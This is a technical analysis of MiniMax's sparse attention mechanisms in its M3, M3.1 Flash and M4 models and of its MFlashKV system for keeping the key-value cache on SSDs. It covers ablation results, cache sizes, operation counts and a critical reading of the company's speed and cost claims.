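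Getting even that far took special software. A straightforward program would go through the tokens one by one and load the 16 blocks that each token needs. It would do only about 16 operations per byte loaded from memory, too few to keep a GPU busy. MiniMax's program instead goes through the blocks, loading each one once and processing all the tokens that need it, which raises the figure to about 85.

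When the work is done in this order, the result for each token arrives in up to 16 parts, which the program has to merge with the right softmax weights. Tokens also select some blocks far more often than others. Nearly every token selects the first block, so the program splits the work on that block among many of the GPU's processors. In its launch post for M3, MiniMax says the program is more than four times as fast as two open-source programs for block-sparse attention.

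Softmax never changes the order of scores, so the selection step ranks the raw scores and skips the exponentials. For 128,000 tokens, MiniMax's routine selected the blocks in 0.78 milliseconds, compared with 3.97 milliseconds for the standard routine in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

### Does the block size matter?

Large blocks make all of this faster, because there are fewer to rank and the work comes in larger pieces. They also make the selection cruder. A group can read from at most 16 separate places in a text with 128-token blocks, but could read from 64 with 32-token blocks and the same total number of tokens.

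An appendix to the paper compares three block sizes, keeping the number of selected tokens constant:

| RULER | 32-token blocks | 64-token blocks | 128-token blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 72.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 66.1 | 65.3 | 64.6 |

Measures of text prediction were almost identical across block sizes. MiniMax concluded that larger blocks reduced quality only slightly, and used blocks of 128 tokens. The RULER scores fit that conclusion, since differences of a point or so could easily be noise. But at 32,000 tokens, the longer of the two lengths tested, the score falls with each increase in block size. A text of a million tokens has about 30 times as many places where something relevant could be. M4's MSA2 uses blocks of only 16 tokens.

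### The 109-billion-parameter experiment

The main evidence that MSA preserves quality comes from a smaller model with M3's arrangement of heads. It has 109 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active per token, and 41 layers. MiniMax trained three versions, each on 3 trillion tokens of text, images and video. One used full attention throughout. Another used MSA after an initial warmup of 40 billion tokens. The third used full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens and then switched to MSA for the remaining 400 billion, the first 40 billion of which were warmup.

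MiniMax gave all three the same 30 tests. The table shows the average score for each kind of test:

| Tests | Full attention | MSA from the start | Switched to MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and reasoning (7) | 58.0 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Mathematics (4) | 46.8 | 49.1 | 46.1 |
| Code (4) | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.2 |
| RULER, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens (2) | 77.4 | 80.9 | 76.5 |
| Images (7) | 56.5 | 59.6 | 56.1 |
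| Video (6) | 41.4 | 45.5 | 40.7 |

The model that used MSA from the start beat the full-attention model on 24 of the 30 tests. Its biggest gains were on VisualWebBench, which tests models on web pages (68.4 vs. 55.6), and EgoSchema, which tests them on first-person videos (37.6 vs. 29.6). It did slightly worse on BBH (66.6 vs. 67.7) and on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images (45.9 vs. 46.8).

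The model that switched was about level with full attention, scoring higher 14 times, lower 15 times and the same once. It lost the most on EgoSchema (25.8), on questions about charts (71.4 against 75.0) and on the programming test HumanEval (57.9 against 61.0). All three models predicted the text of agent tasks almost equally well.

The improvement from attending to fewer tokens is odd, since full attention can always learn to give irrelevant tokens almost no weight. MiniMax suggests that a model trained with sparse attention from the start adapts to it. Chance may also have contributed, because there was only one training run of each kind and two runs of the same design can differ by a few points. The results are good evidence that MSA doesn't seriously reduce performance on tests like these, but much weaker evidence that it improves performance.

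For longer texts, MiniMax took the model that had switched to MSA, trained it on about 140 billion more tokens of long text, and tested it at 128,000 tokens. It used RULER and HELMET, a collection of long-context tests that includes more practical tasks:

| Test at 128,000 tokens | Full attention | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| HELMET, overall | 46.5 | 45.9 |
| – learning from examples in the context | 70.4 | 72.8 |
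| – reranking and answering from retrieved documents | 34.6 | 32.5 |
| RULER, overall | 72.0 | 72.1 |
| – finding several planted items | 96.6 | 98.9 |
| – finding the most common words | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| – answering questions | 47.8 | 46.8 |
| – tracking variables | 97.8 | 96.8 |

Variable tracking is the most interesting of these in light of M2, because it is a simple form of the multi-hop reasoning in which MiniMax's hybrids with lightning attention had proved weak. The model has to follow a chain of assignments, such as X = 5, Y = X, Z = Y, scattered through a long text. MSA lost only a point, but both models scored near the top of the scale, so the test would not show a weakness that appears only in harder chains. The hybrids' weakness had shown only in a larger model, and M3 is about four times the size of the model tested here.

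The quality tests also stop at 128,000 tokens, while the headline figures for speed and computation are for a million. A group selects 16 of about 1,000 blocks at 128,000 tokens, and still only 16 at a million, where there are eight times as many to choose from. The paper does not test whether the Index Branch still finds the right blocks at that length. MiniMax lists a remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work and suggests longer sparse training, more selected blocks or a better scoring function.

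MiniMax reported that M3 scored 49.3 on LOCA-Bench at 256,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3*. Without a full-attention version of M3 for comparison, that score doesn't isolate the effect of MSA.

### M3's launch claims have a different baseline

MiniMax's launch figures for M3 look inconsistent with the paper at first. M3 gains less than the paper's test in prefill and twice as much in decoding:

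| At one million tokens | Paper | M3 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Full attention with the same heads | M2 |
| Computation per token | 1/28.4 (attention only) | 1/20 |
| Prefill | 14.2 times as fast | over 9 times |
| Decoding | 7.6 times as fast | over 15 times |

The launch post compares M3 with "the previous-generation model", which the model card identifies as M2. The launch figures therefore reflect other differences between the two models as well as sparse attention. One is the size of the cache. The later M2.7, which has the same attention design as M2, needs about 240 GB for a million tokens, while M3's keys and values take 123 GB at two bytes per value. Even with full attention, M3 would read about half as much during decoding, which could explain most of the difference between 7.6 and 15.

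No customer could have used M2 at a million tokens anyway, since its window stopped at 192,000.

M3 doesn't use MSA in every layer, either. In the configuration that SemiAnalysis describes, the first three of 60 layers use full attention. By the paper's formula, those three layers need 51.5 billion operations per token at full length, while the 57 sparse layers together need 34.4 billion. The saving over 60 layers of full attention is therefore 12-fold, not the 28.4-fold it would be if every layer used MSA. MiniMax's figure of 1/20 is hard to check against this, because the launch post doesn't say what the figure counts and M2's layers have a different shape.

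### M3.1 Flash

MiniMax launched M3.1 Flash on October 19 and released the weights on October 23. The model is the same size as M3 and also accepts up to a million tokens, as TechNode's *MiniMax releases open weights for 428-billion-parameter M3.1 Flash model* (2026) reported. Its first three layers, which used full attention in M3, now use sparse attention like the rest, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax开源M3.1 Flash* (2026). Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash*, a guide to running the model locally, also describes sparse attention in all layers. If the attention heads are the same as M3's, changing these three of the 60 layers cuts the attention computation at full length by 58%, from 86 billion operations per token to 36 billion.

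The other change to attention was that M3.1 Flash stores its keys, values and index keys in four bits instead of eight, while the queries stay at eight. The cache for keys and values shrinks from 61,440 to 34,560 bytes per token by vLLM's count, or from 64 GB to 36 GB at full length. The saving is 44% rather than half because the four-bit format also stores a scale factor for every small group of numbers. Rounding this coarse can damage a model, so MiniMax applied it during training to let the parameters adjust.

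The smaller cache lets a provider serve more people at once. On four NVIDIA B300 chips, vLLM could fit 76 conversations of 256,000 tokens each, compared with 28 for M3. Part of that gain comes from the weights, which shrank from 451.5 GB to 250.1 GB when MiniMax moved most of the experts to four bits as well.

MiniMax says M3.1 Flash runs nearly three times as fast as its predecessor in online use, and attributes its efficiency to "more aggressive sparsity." The attention changes don't account for all of the speedup. M3.1 Flash also has the smaller experts and comes with a draft model for speculative decoding, and both speed up short conversations, where attention is a small part of the work.

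With all 60 layers sparse, the Index Branch accounts for 89% of the attention computation at full length, and it still has to read an index key for every earlier token. vLLM divided a conversation's index keys among four GB300 chips, so each chip scores only part of the text. This made the Index Branch up to 3.3 times as fast at 512,000 tokens.

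## December 2026: the attention mechanism in M4

M4's attention mechanism, MSA2, builds on M3's MSA. It keeps the Index Branch, which selects blocks, and the Main Branch, which attends to them. Each head still attends to at most 2,048 tokens. MiniMax did not return to linear attention. According to its launch page, all 68 layers use MSA2, so M4, like M3.1 Flash, has no full-attention layers.

MiniMax describes the mechanism in a technical report, *Scaling Model Intelligence Under Compute Constraints*. The details below come from 박's summary of the report, *MiniMax M4 출시*.

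| | MSA (M3) | MSA2 (M4) |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that use it | 57 of 60 | 68 of 68 |
| Query heads | 64 | 128 |
| KV heads | 4 | 1 |
| Numbers stored per token and layer | 1,024 | 256 |
| Tokens per block | 128 | 16 |
| Blocks selected | 16 for each of 4 groups | 128 for all heads |
| Tokens each head attends to | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Index query heads | 4 | 16 |
| Index keys | one per token | one per four tokens |
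| Where the selection for layer n happens | layer n | layer n−2 |

### One stored vector for 128 heads

For every token, a layer of M3 stores four keys and four values of 128 numbers each, 1,024 numbers in all. A layer of M4 stores a single vector of 256 numbers, which all 128 query heads use both as the key and as the value. At one byte per number, the cache takes

68 layers × 256 numbers × 1 byte = 17,408 bytes per token

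or about 17.4 GB for a million tokens. With MSA's 1,024 numbers, the same 68 layers would need 69.6 GB. Neither figure includes the index keys.

Ordinary multi-query attention with heads of dimension 128 would use as much memory as M4's attention, because it stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. M4 uses one vector as both key and value, so its keys are twice as long without using more memory.

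Using the same vector as both key and value causes a problem with word order. The dot product of a query and a key doesn't depend on where the two tokens are in the text, so M4 marks positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE). RoPE splits the numbers in a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two rotated vectors then also depends on the distance between the tokens, which is useful for matching. Rotation is unwanted in a value because the same word would contribute different vectors at positions 100 and 1,100.

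M4 therefore rotates only 64 of the 256 numbers and leaves those 64 out of the value. Let u_j be the 192 unrotated numbers of token j, r_j the other 64 before rotation, and R_j the rotation for position j. Then

k_j = (u_j, R_j r_j) and v_j = u_j

If the query of token i is (a_i, R_i b_i), the score before scaling is

q_i · k_j = a_i · u_j + b_i · R_{j−i} r_j

Only the second term depends on position, through the distance j − i. MiniMax could also have used all 256 numbers as the value and rotated the output back afterwards, but decided against it because the chip stores intermediate results in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and rounding them before the reverse rotation introduces errors.

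Sharing one vector makes attention somewhat less flexible. With separate keys and values, a token's key can hold the information used to find it, such as a person's name, while its value holds the information to retrieve, such as that person's phone number. In M4, both have to fit into the same 192 numbers, apart from whatever the 64 rotated numbers can contribute to the search. A head can still search by one part of the vector and retrieve another, but there is less room for each. M4 has twice as many query heads as M3, which may partly make up for this.

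Sharing keys and values between query heads also changes how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it reads. Yang (2026), in *Why MLA and MTP Fight Each Other*, calculates this ratio for decoding with a cache that stores each number in two bytes. When every query head has its own keys and values, the chip does one operation per byte. For grouped-query and multi-query attention, the ratio depends only on the number of heads, because context length and head size cancel out.

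The same reasoning gives 32 operations per byte for M3's heads at one byte per number, since 16 query heads use each stored number and each use takes a multiplication and an addition. For M4 it gives

128 heads × 2 × (256 + 192) / 256 = 448 operations per byte

This is 14 times as many. It suits decoding, in which chips usually wait for memory while their arithmetic units sit partly idle.

But speculative decoding uses the same idle computing capacity. Yang discusses Su Jianlin's remark about MLA, DeepSeek's older attention design, which behaves during decoding like multi-query attention with very long heads. Su argues that MLA already uses most of that capacity, so speculative decoding helps less. M4 could face the same limit, especially on Huawei's 950DT, which has half the memory bandwidth of NVIDIA's GB300 but only 13% of its computing power, so it can do about a quarter as much arithmetic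 per byte read from memory.

### 128 small blocks, the same for every head

MSA selects 16 blocks of 128 tokens, and MSA2 selects 128 blocks of 16. If a program uses a variable in 100 widely separated places, a group of heads in M3 can attend to at most 16 of them at once, and each comes with more than a hundred neighbouring tokens that may be irrelevant. In M4, the group can attend to all 100. The 16-token block also suits M4's storage, because at 256 bytes per token it fills exactly one 4,096-byte SSD page.

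MiniMax's tests of MSA in June had pointed weakly in this direction at 32,000 tokens, though the smallest block in them was 32 tokens.

In M3, groups of heads select blocks separately, so a layer can cover up to 61 different blocks, or 7,808 tokens. M4 drops this separate selection, and every head in a layer uses the same 128 blocks. A layer of M4 can therefore reach twice as many separate places as a layer of M3, but only about a quarter as many tokens.

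M4 drops separate selection for each group of attention heads, a feature MiniMax had promoted. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* presents it as one of two features that distinguish MSA from earlier designs such as DeepSeek's DSA, in which all heads share one selection. In *Flash-MSA*, which describes open-source software for training models with MSA, Nanduru (2026) expects separate selection to make a layer more expressive, because there is some evidence that attention heads naturally attend to different tokens. M4's heads must share one list, which may be enough when each head needs a few short passages but too small when several heads each need a long one.

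Heads that share one stored vector could still select blocks separately, but the chip would then have to load a different set of blocks for each group, and much of the saving from sharing would disappear.

The shared list is probably what makes such small blocks practical. MSA's prefill program processes the text block by block. MiniMax estimates that the number of operations per byte is then about two-thirds of the number of tokens in a block. That gives 85 operations per byte in M3, but would give only 11 with blocks of 16 tokens. Processing the text token by token gives roughly as many operations per byte as there are query heads sharing a KV head, which is 16 in M3 and 128 in M4, so this order is better for M4.

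MSA's program uses the GPU's matrix units to multiply matrices with 128 rows, one per query. A single M3 token supplies only 16 queries per KV head, so the program has to collect eight tokens that need the same block. In M4, one token is enough because it supplies all 128 queries.

Smaller blocks do make selection slower, since a text of 1,048,576 tokens has 65,536 blocks of 16 tokens, eight times as many as in M3. MiniMax's timings of MSA on NVIDIA's H800 show how quickly the cost rises:

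| Input length | Selecting 16 blocks of 128 tokens | Selecting 32 blocks of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | 0.78 ms | 1.99 ms |
| 512,000 tokens | 7.88 ms | 21.33 ms |

Halving the block size while doubling the number of blocks selected made the routine take about 2.6 times as long. Going from 128-token blocks to 16-token blocks takes three such steps, so the routine would take 17 to 20 times as long. M4 selects blocks once per layer for each token instead of four times, which would reduce the net increase to four to five times as long. This estimate is rough because MiniMax may well have written a new routine for M4.

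### More index heads, fewer index keys

M3's Index Branch has four query heads, one for each group, and M4's has 16. In both models, all index queries in a layer share one index key of 128 numbers per position. M4 merges every four consecutive index keys into one, using a sum with learned weights. The Main Branch still uses each token's original keys and values.

DeepSeek's V4 models also merge four tokens into one, but they merge the entries that the main attention reads. V4-Flash selects 512 merged entries, which stand for 2,048 tokens. M4 therefore keeps more detail for the main attention but needs a larger cache.

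Since all of M4's heads use one list of blocks, its 16 index heads have to combine their scores into a single ranking. DSA has the same task and scores token j for query token i as

I_ij = Σ_h w_ih · max(0, q_ih · k_j)

Here h runs over the index heads, and the weights w_ih depend on token i. A head with no match adds nothing to the sum rather than lowering it. MSA2 needs some rule of this kind, though not necessarily the same one.

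*MiniMax M4 출시* reports that merging cuts the Index Branch's computation and its key storage to a quarter. For computation, that is a quarter of what 16 heads would otherwise need. Compared with MSA, the amount of arithmetic for an input of N tokens is exactly the same:

MSA: 4 heads × 128 × N²

MSA2: 16 heads × 128 × N² / 4

MiniMax in effect used the saving to have four times as many heads. The index keys still take less storage than in MSA, with 32 numbers per token per layer instead of 128. Over 68 layers, at one byte per number, the index keys of a million tokens take 2.2 GB instead of 8.7 GB. The total cache, including these keys, is 19.6 GB.

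The smaller index keys matter most in decoding. To produce one token at the end of a million-token text, the chip has to read all 2.2 GB of index keys. The 2,048 selected tokens add only 36 MB over all 68 layers. M4's Index Branch accounts for nearly all the attention data that the chip reads at this length, and it would still do so if the index keys were half the size.

Merging can also hide a relevant token, much as averaging over a block does. The dot product is linear, so the score of a merged key is the weighted sum of the four scores it replaces, and a group with one strong match can rank below a group with four weak ones. If the weights depend on the tokens, the model can learn to favour the informative ones. The 16 index heads also help, because each can detect something different.

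*AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) tested a much cruder form of merging. The method, called HiSA, speeds up DSA by first ranking whole blocks by the average of their index keys, then scoring the individual tokens in the best blocks. On the GLM-5.3 model, with room for 8,000 candidate tokens, HiSA found 83.9% of the tokens that full scoring would have selected from a text of 16,000 tokens, but only 41.8% at 256,000 tokens. The averages hid some useful keys, and as the text grew, there were more blocks to choose from for the same number of places.

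M4 merges only four keys at a time, and MiniMax trained the model with the merging in place, so HiSA's losses do not directly apply to it. But M4 selects 128 blocks however long the text is, so competition for selection still grows with the text's length.

### Selecting two layers ahead

In M3, each layer selects its own blocks and then has to wait for the result. In M4, layer n−2 selects the blocks for layer n, so the chip can make the selection, and fetch any blocks that are on the SSD, while it computes the layers in between. According to MiniMax's launch page, this hides the index computation completely. The overlap removes waiting time, but the chip still has to do the arithmetic. Overlapping therefore works well in decoding, when the arithmetic units are often idle, but less well in the prefill of a long text, which keeps them busy.

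Selecting early is possible because a layer adds its result to a token's vector instead of replacing it, so the vector at layer n−2 usually resembles the one at layer n. Other systems also rely on this similarity between layers. GLM-5.3 selects tokens in some layers and reuses the selection in others, which works because neighbouring layers tend to select mostly the same tokens. *PIVOT* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions SparDA, which uses a small predictor to fetch the next layer's blocks in advance. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* describes another predictor, which estimates which parts of the context a model will need and keeps only those in GPU memory.

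The drawback is that the selection can't use anything the model finds out in the meantime. For example, a question might ask where the author of a book was born. One layer finds the author's name, and a later layer has to find the passage about the author's birthplace. In M3, the next layer can search for the name. In M4, the next layer can use the name to select blocks, but the selection takes effect two layers later. If M4's Index Branch reads the input of its layer, as M3's does, a chain of dependent searches can advance only every third layer. M4's 68 layers would therefore allow at most 23 such searches, compared with 68 without the delay.

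That is still more than most questions need, and a model that reasons in writing can also start a new search with each token it writes. But MiniMax found that its lightning-attention hybrids were weak at multi-hop reasoning, and this weakness appeared only in a larger model, so the change needs a direct test.

### What the factors of 4.48 and 8 measure

MiniMax's launch page puts the improvement over the previous version at 4.48 times in prefill throughput and 8 times in decoding throughput. A reader would naturally take this to mean that M4 processes and writes tokens that much faster. In *MiniMax M4 출시*, the same two numbers have a narrower meaning. They compare attention kernels, the programs that compute the Main Branch on the chip, and they leave out both the scoring and the selection of blocks. The unit is operations per second. Each design has its original arrangement of heads, and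 MSA's speed counts as 1:

| | Training, forward pass | Training, backward pass | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro's attention (CSA) | 3.57 | 0.96 | 3.26 | 6.30 |
| MSA2 | 3.98 | 1.54 | 4.48 | 8.00 |

The forward pass computes the model's output, and the backward pass computes the gradients for training. Both training columns use 16-bit numbers, and the other two use 8-bit numbers. The summary also mentions GLM's DSA as an entry in this chart but doesn't give its figures.

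Operations per second would translate into tokens per second only if both designs needed the same number of operations per token. They don't. Over the 2,048 selected tokens, the Main Branch needs

MSA: 2 × 64 heads × (128 + 128) × 2,048 = 0.067 billion operations

MSA2: 2 × 128 heads × (256 + 192) × 2,048 = 0.235 billion operations

M4 does 3.5 times as much work per token in each layer as M3. If the chart's MSA has M3's heads, the Main Branch of MSA2 processes about 1.3 times as many tokens per second in prefill (4.48 / 3.5) and 2.3 times as many in decoding (8 / 3.5). These gains are much smaller than 4.48 and 8, but they come with more heads and longer keys. The figures don't include the Index Branch.

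The DeepSeek row suggests that most of the improvement comes from having all query heads share a single KV head. V4 does this too, and its CSA uses the chip far more efficiently than MSA, except in the backward pass. MSA2 leads CSA by a factor of only 1.37 in prefill and 1.27 in decoding. M3's four KV heads seem to have made MSA hard to run efficiently, especially in decoding, where there are few tokens to process together. M4 has 128 query heads per KV head, 8 times M3's 16, which may be why the decoding figure is 8.00.

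The Index Branch accounts for a larger share of the attention data read as the text gets longer. At a million tokens, MSA2 reads about a quarter as much attention data per layer during decoding as MSA does, because its index keys are a quarter of the size. If memory bandwidth is the limit, attention as a whole could run up to four times faster at that length.

### Indexing still grows with the square of the length

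As in MSA, every new token has to score all the earlier text, though now in groups of four tokens. In operations per token and layer, averaged over the input:

| | MSA (billion) | MSA2 (billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Index Branch, input of 131,072 tokens | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Index Branch, input of 1,048,576 tokens | 0.537 | 0.537 |
| Main Branch, both lengths | 0.067 | 0.235 |

At the longer length, a layer needs 0.772 billion operations per token with MSA2 and 0.604 billion with MSA. Full attention with M4's heads would need 60.1 billion, 78 times as many as MSA2. Although MSA2 needs more operations than MSA, its reduction relative to full attention is larger than MSA's 28-fold reduction, mostly because full attention with 128 long heads would need so many operations.

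Over 68 layers, MSA2 uses about 52 billion operations per token, in addition to the roughly 132 billion for M4's active parameters. The Index Branch accounts for 37 billion, a fifth of the combined total. That share is manageable, and the Index Branch would need half as many operations if the context length were halved.

Measured times are less encouraging, at least for other models. Park and Hwu, who work at NVIDIA, timed the prefill of a million tokens on eight B200 chips. Scoring and selection took 53% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 58% on GLM-5.3. They took 2.4 times as long as the sparse attention on the DeepSeek model and 5.2 times as long on GLM. DeepSeek already reduces this work by merging four tokens into one entry, as M4 does with its index keys, and GLM does so by reusing selections across layers. Both still processed fewer than half as many tokens per second at a million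 tokens as at 256,000.

Counting operations understates the problem because ranking the scores takes hardly any multiplication but a lot of comparing and moving data. On GLM-5.3, the ranking alone took nearly twice as long as the sparse attention. M4 ranks blocks instead of single tokens, so it has a sixteenth as many items to rank as GLM. It also uses 66 billion active parameters for each token, so indexing's share of the time could well be smaller than in these two models, although indexing time grows with context length in the same way.

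Researchers have found two kinds of redundancy in this work. Liu and colleagues at Tencent found that adjacent tokens in DeepSeek-V3.2 share 80% to 90% of their selections. Their method, PIVOT, averages the index queries of four neighbouring tokens and scans the whole text once with the result. It keeps twice as many candidates as it needs, and each of the four tokens then makes its own selection from these. In decoding, PIVOT groups a token with the drafts from speculative decoding, which the model has to process together anyway. It made the index step up to four times as fast and the whole model up to 1.6 times as fast on long texts, with about the same accuracy.

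AttentionIndex instead groups similar index keys into clusters, with about 128 keys each on GLM-5.3. For each token, it first scores one representative of each cluster and then only the keys in the best clusters. At a million tokens, this raised prefill throughput by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. On both models, the version with 16,000 candidates (counted in merged entries on DeepSeek) still found about 87% of what full scoring selects.

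Both methods reduce the amount of work without changing how it grows with the length of the text. PIVOT divides the scan by the group size. AttentionIndex still scores every cluster, and the number of clusters grows with the text. Neither requires retraining the model, so something similar might work for MSA2, whose single list of blocks for all heads resembles DSA's single list of tokens. M4 currently selects two layers ahead, which addresses the waiting but does not change the amount of work.

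### The missing quality comparison

For MSA, MiniMax trained three versions of one model on equal amounts of data, with and without sparse attention. Neither the launch page nor *MiniMax M4 출시* includes such an ablation (an experiment that changes one component and keeps everything else the same) for MSA2. They report memory and speed instead. MiniMax says it kept training stable while reducing the memory per token, but a model can train stably and still be worse at finding things in a long text.

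M4's benchmark scores don't show whether MSA2 is better or worse than MSA. M4 has over six times as many parameters as M3 and was trained differently, so it could score higher even if MSA2 were somewhat worse. MSA2's smaller blocks and additional index heads should help M4 find scattered details, while its shared list, merged keys and early selection should make that harder. A single score for the whole model can't separate these effects.

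The kind of benchmark matters too. When Park and Hwu ran GLM-5.3 using HiSA with 24,000 candidates instead of full scoring, its score on RULER's synthetic retrieval tasks fell from 81.8 to 62.6. On LongBench v2, whose questions require more reasoning, it fell only from 63.8 to 61.0. A model can miss many of the tokens it should have selected and still do nearly as well on a respected long-context benchmark. A good result for M4 on a test like LongBench v2 would therefore be weak evidence that MSA2 selects the right blocks.

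Once MiniMax releases the weights, outsiders can check part of this directly. They can compute M4's attention scores over a whole text and measure how much of the attention weight falls on the blocks that the Index Branch selected, as MiniMax did for MSA in June. Testing the shared list or the early selection would require training a second model without them, because M4 learned to work with both. At M4's size, probably only MiniMax could do that.

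## Keeping M4's cache on SSD, and running and training it at long context

M4 attends to only about 0.2% of a million-token context at each step, but the selection changes from token to token, so the server has to keep the keys and values for the whole context. An agent might read a configuration file early in a task, ignore it for hundreds of steps, and need one line of it when a test fails. Without the stored keys and values for that line, M4 would have to process the file again.

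Most of the cache is therefore unused at any moment and could be kept in slower, cheaper memory. MFlashKV stores it on SSDs and fetches blocks as M4 selects them.

### What stays in HBM

M4's cache for a million tokens takes up 17.4 GB for keys and values and 2.2 GB for index keys, at one byte per number. MFlashKV keeps the full set of keys and values on SSDs, either in the same machine or elsewhere on the network. HBM holds the index keys of active conversations, the first and most recent blocks of each text, and copies of older blocks that the model reads often.

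The index keys have to stay in HBM because the Index Branch scores all the earlier text for every new token. At 100 tokens a second, reading the 2.2 GB of keys from SSDs would take 218 GB/s for a single user, while a fast current SSD delivers about 14 GB/s. The first and most recent blocks also stay in HBM because MiniMax found in tests of M3's attention that nearly every token selects them, so the server would otherwise fetch them repeatedly.

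A conversation of a million tokens then needs 2.2 GB of HBM, plus some room for frequently read blocks, instead of 19.6 GB. DeepSeek's September model needs 890 bytes per token, less than the 2,176 bytes that M4's index keys alone take.

Keeping most of the cache on SSD lets the same chips serve more users. Suppose a provider runs M4 on 32 chips with 144 GB of HBM each, half as much as NVIDIA's GB300 has. At one byte per parameter, the weights leave 1,868 GB free. With the whole cache in HBM, that is enough for 95 conversations of a million tokens, or about three per chip. If each conversation keeps only its index keys and 0.4 GB of often-read blocks in HBM, about 22 fit per chip. Real numbers would be lower, since the chips also need working memory.

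### From selection to attention

For each output token, the chip and MFlashKV go through these steps to prepare the attention in layer n:

1. During layer n−2, the Index Branch selects 128 blocks for layer n.
2. MFlashKV checks which of those blocks are already in HBM and plans reads for the rest.
3. The chip submits the reads and carries on computing the layers before n while the SSDs respond.
4. Once all 128 blocks are in HBM, the attention in layer n starts.

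In most computers, the main processor sends requests to storage, so the AI chip would have to go through it for each of 68 layers, for every token. MFlashKV lets the AI chip send the requests itself. On Huawei's 950DT, the chip's vector cores do this through an interface called UDMA, according to *MiniMax 开源 MFlashKV* (杨, 2026), a report on MiniMax's open-source release of the software.

Large providers often run prefill and decoding on separate chips, and the decoding chip usually receives the whole cache before it starts generating tokens. With MFlashKV, according to 杨, the decoding chip loads blocks of the cache while it generates, so each request takes up less HBM and a chip can handle more requests at once.

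### When a read is late

In MiniMax's test of the SSD version, M4 took a median of 14.2 milliseconds per output token, according to 快科技's *仅0.6%成本绕过HBM卡脖子 国产大模型MiniMax开源MFlashKV优化技术* (2026). Spread evenly over 68 layers, that is 0.21 milliseconds per layer. A read for layer n can run during all of layer n−1 and perhaps part of layer n−2, so it has between 0.2 and 0.4 milliseconds to finish. A flash drive typically needs about 0.1 milliseconds for a small read, and a drive elsewhere on the network needs somewhat longer. Most reads should finish in time, but the margin is small.

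If even one block is late, the layer has to wait for it. Chips normally process many users' tokens together, so the other users wait too. Suppose 16 users share a chip, 90% of the selected blocks are already in HBM, and one read in a thousand is late. Each layer then needs about 205 reads, and the chance that at least one of them is late is

1 − 0.999^205 = 18.5%

That would be 12 or 13 interrupted layers for every token. The time lost depends on how late the reads are, but interruptions this frequent are why a system like this needs drives with consistent response times as well as high average speed.

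Such delays seem to be rare or short, judging by MiniMax's own figures. 快科技 reports that the SSD version reached 99.3% of the throughput of a version that kept the whole cache in HBM.

### How much data the SSDs have to deliver

Because each block fills exactly one 4,096-byte SSD page, a drive can read it without also reading parts of its neighbours. If none of the selected blocks were in HBM, each output token would require

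128 blocks × 68 layers × 4,096 bytes = 35.7 MB

in 8,704 separate reads. One user at 100 tokens per second would need 3.6 GB/s. MiniMax reports that a single 950DT produces 1,589 tokens per second for all its users combined, which would need 57 GB/s. The table shows how quickly that falls as more of the blocks come from HBM:

| Selected blocks already in HBM | One user at 100 tokens/s | One chip at 1,589 tokens/s | Reads per second for that chip |
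|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 GB/s | 57 GB/s | 13.8 million |
| 50% | 1.8 GB/s | 28 GB/s | 6.9 million |
| 90% | 0.36 GB/s | 5.7 GB/s | 1.4 million |
| 99% | 0.04 GB/s | 0.6 GB/s | 0.14 million |

A fast drive can do roughly three million small random reads per second. Without a cache of often-read blocks, each chip would need about five such drives running at full speed. If the cache served 90% of reads, each chip would need about half of one drive's capacity for reads.

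Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens' selections in DeepSeek-V3.2 overlap by 80% to 90%. If the same held for M4's blocks, keeping just the previous token's selection in HBM would give about the same hit rate and use only 36 MB per user. Keeping more should raise the hit rate. The overlap could be different in M4, which selects blocks instead of single tokens, and it probably drops when an agent moves on to another part of its task.

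M4 writes much less data than it reads. Each new token adds 17,408 bytes to the cache, about a two-thousandth of what M4 reads to produce that token. This helps because writing wears out flash memory. Prefill writes more, since a new million-token input adds 17.4 GB at once.

### What the 99.4% saving refers to

According to 第一财经's *MiniMax开源 MFlashKV* (2026), MiniMax says that using Chinese-made SSDs cuts costs by about 99.4%. This figure appears to be just the price difference between HBM and SSD. 快科技 puts HBM at $220 per gigabyte and SSD at $1.25, which makes SSD 99.4% cheaper. (The article also gives SSD's price as 0.056% of HBM's, which is ten times too low.) Ordinary server memory is priced between the two, at $10 to $34 per gigabyte.

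The saving on the whole cache is smaller because the index keys stay in HBM. At these prices, the memory for a million tokens costs:

| | All in HBM | Keys and values on SSD |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values, 17.4 GB | $3,830 | $22 |
| Index keys, 2.2 GB | $480 | $480 |
| Total | $4,310 | $502 |

That saves 88%, or slightly less once the often-read blocks are included. The saving is still large, but cache memory is only part of the cost of running a model.

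In the same test, the larger capacity raised M4's output throughput to 39% above the all-HBM version's. This figure is more useful to a provider because it measures how much more work the same chips can do. It is far below the sevenfold increase in conversations in the 32-chip example, perhaps because the test conversations were much shorter than a million tokens or the chips hit another limit before running out of memory.

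MiniMax released the software engine that reads and writes the blocks. The open version supports SSDs in the same machine as the 950DT, so others can measure its speed. They can't measure M4's hit rate until they have the weights, because the hit rate depends on which blocks M4 selects.

### 1,589 tokens per second on a Huawei chip

MiniMax's main claim about serving M4 is that one 950DT chip generates 1,589 tokens per second when each user gets 100 per second, as 中国宁波网's *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (2026) reports. That is enough for about 16 users. According to MiniMax's launch page, this is three times the throughput of the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 on NVIDIA's GB300. Kimi would then produce about 530 tokens per second per chip, enough for five users.

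For the comparison, MiniMax measured M4's performance on Huawei's chip and took the GB300 figures from InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), who work on InferenceX, describe how DeepSeek V4's results rose significantly in the weeks after its release as engineers improved the software. Results for Kimi K3.1 and M4 may also rise.

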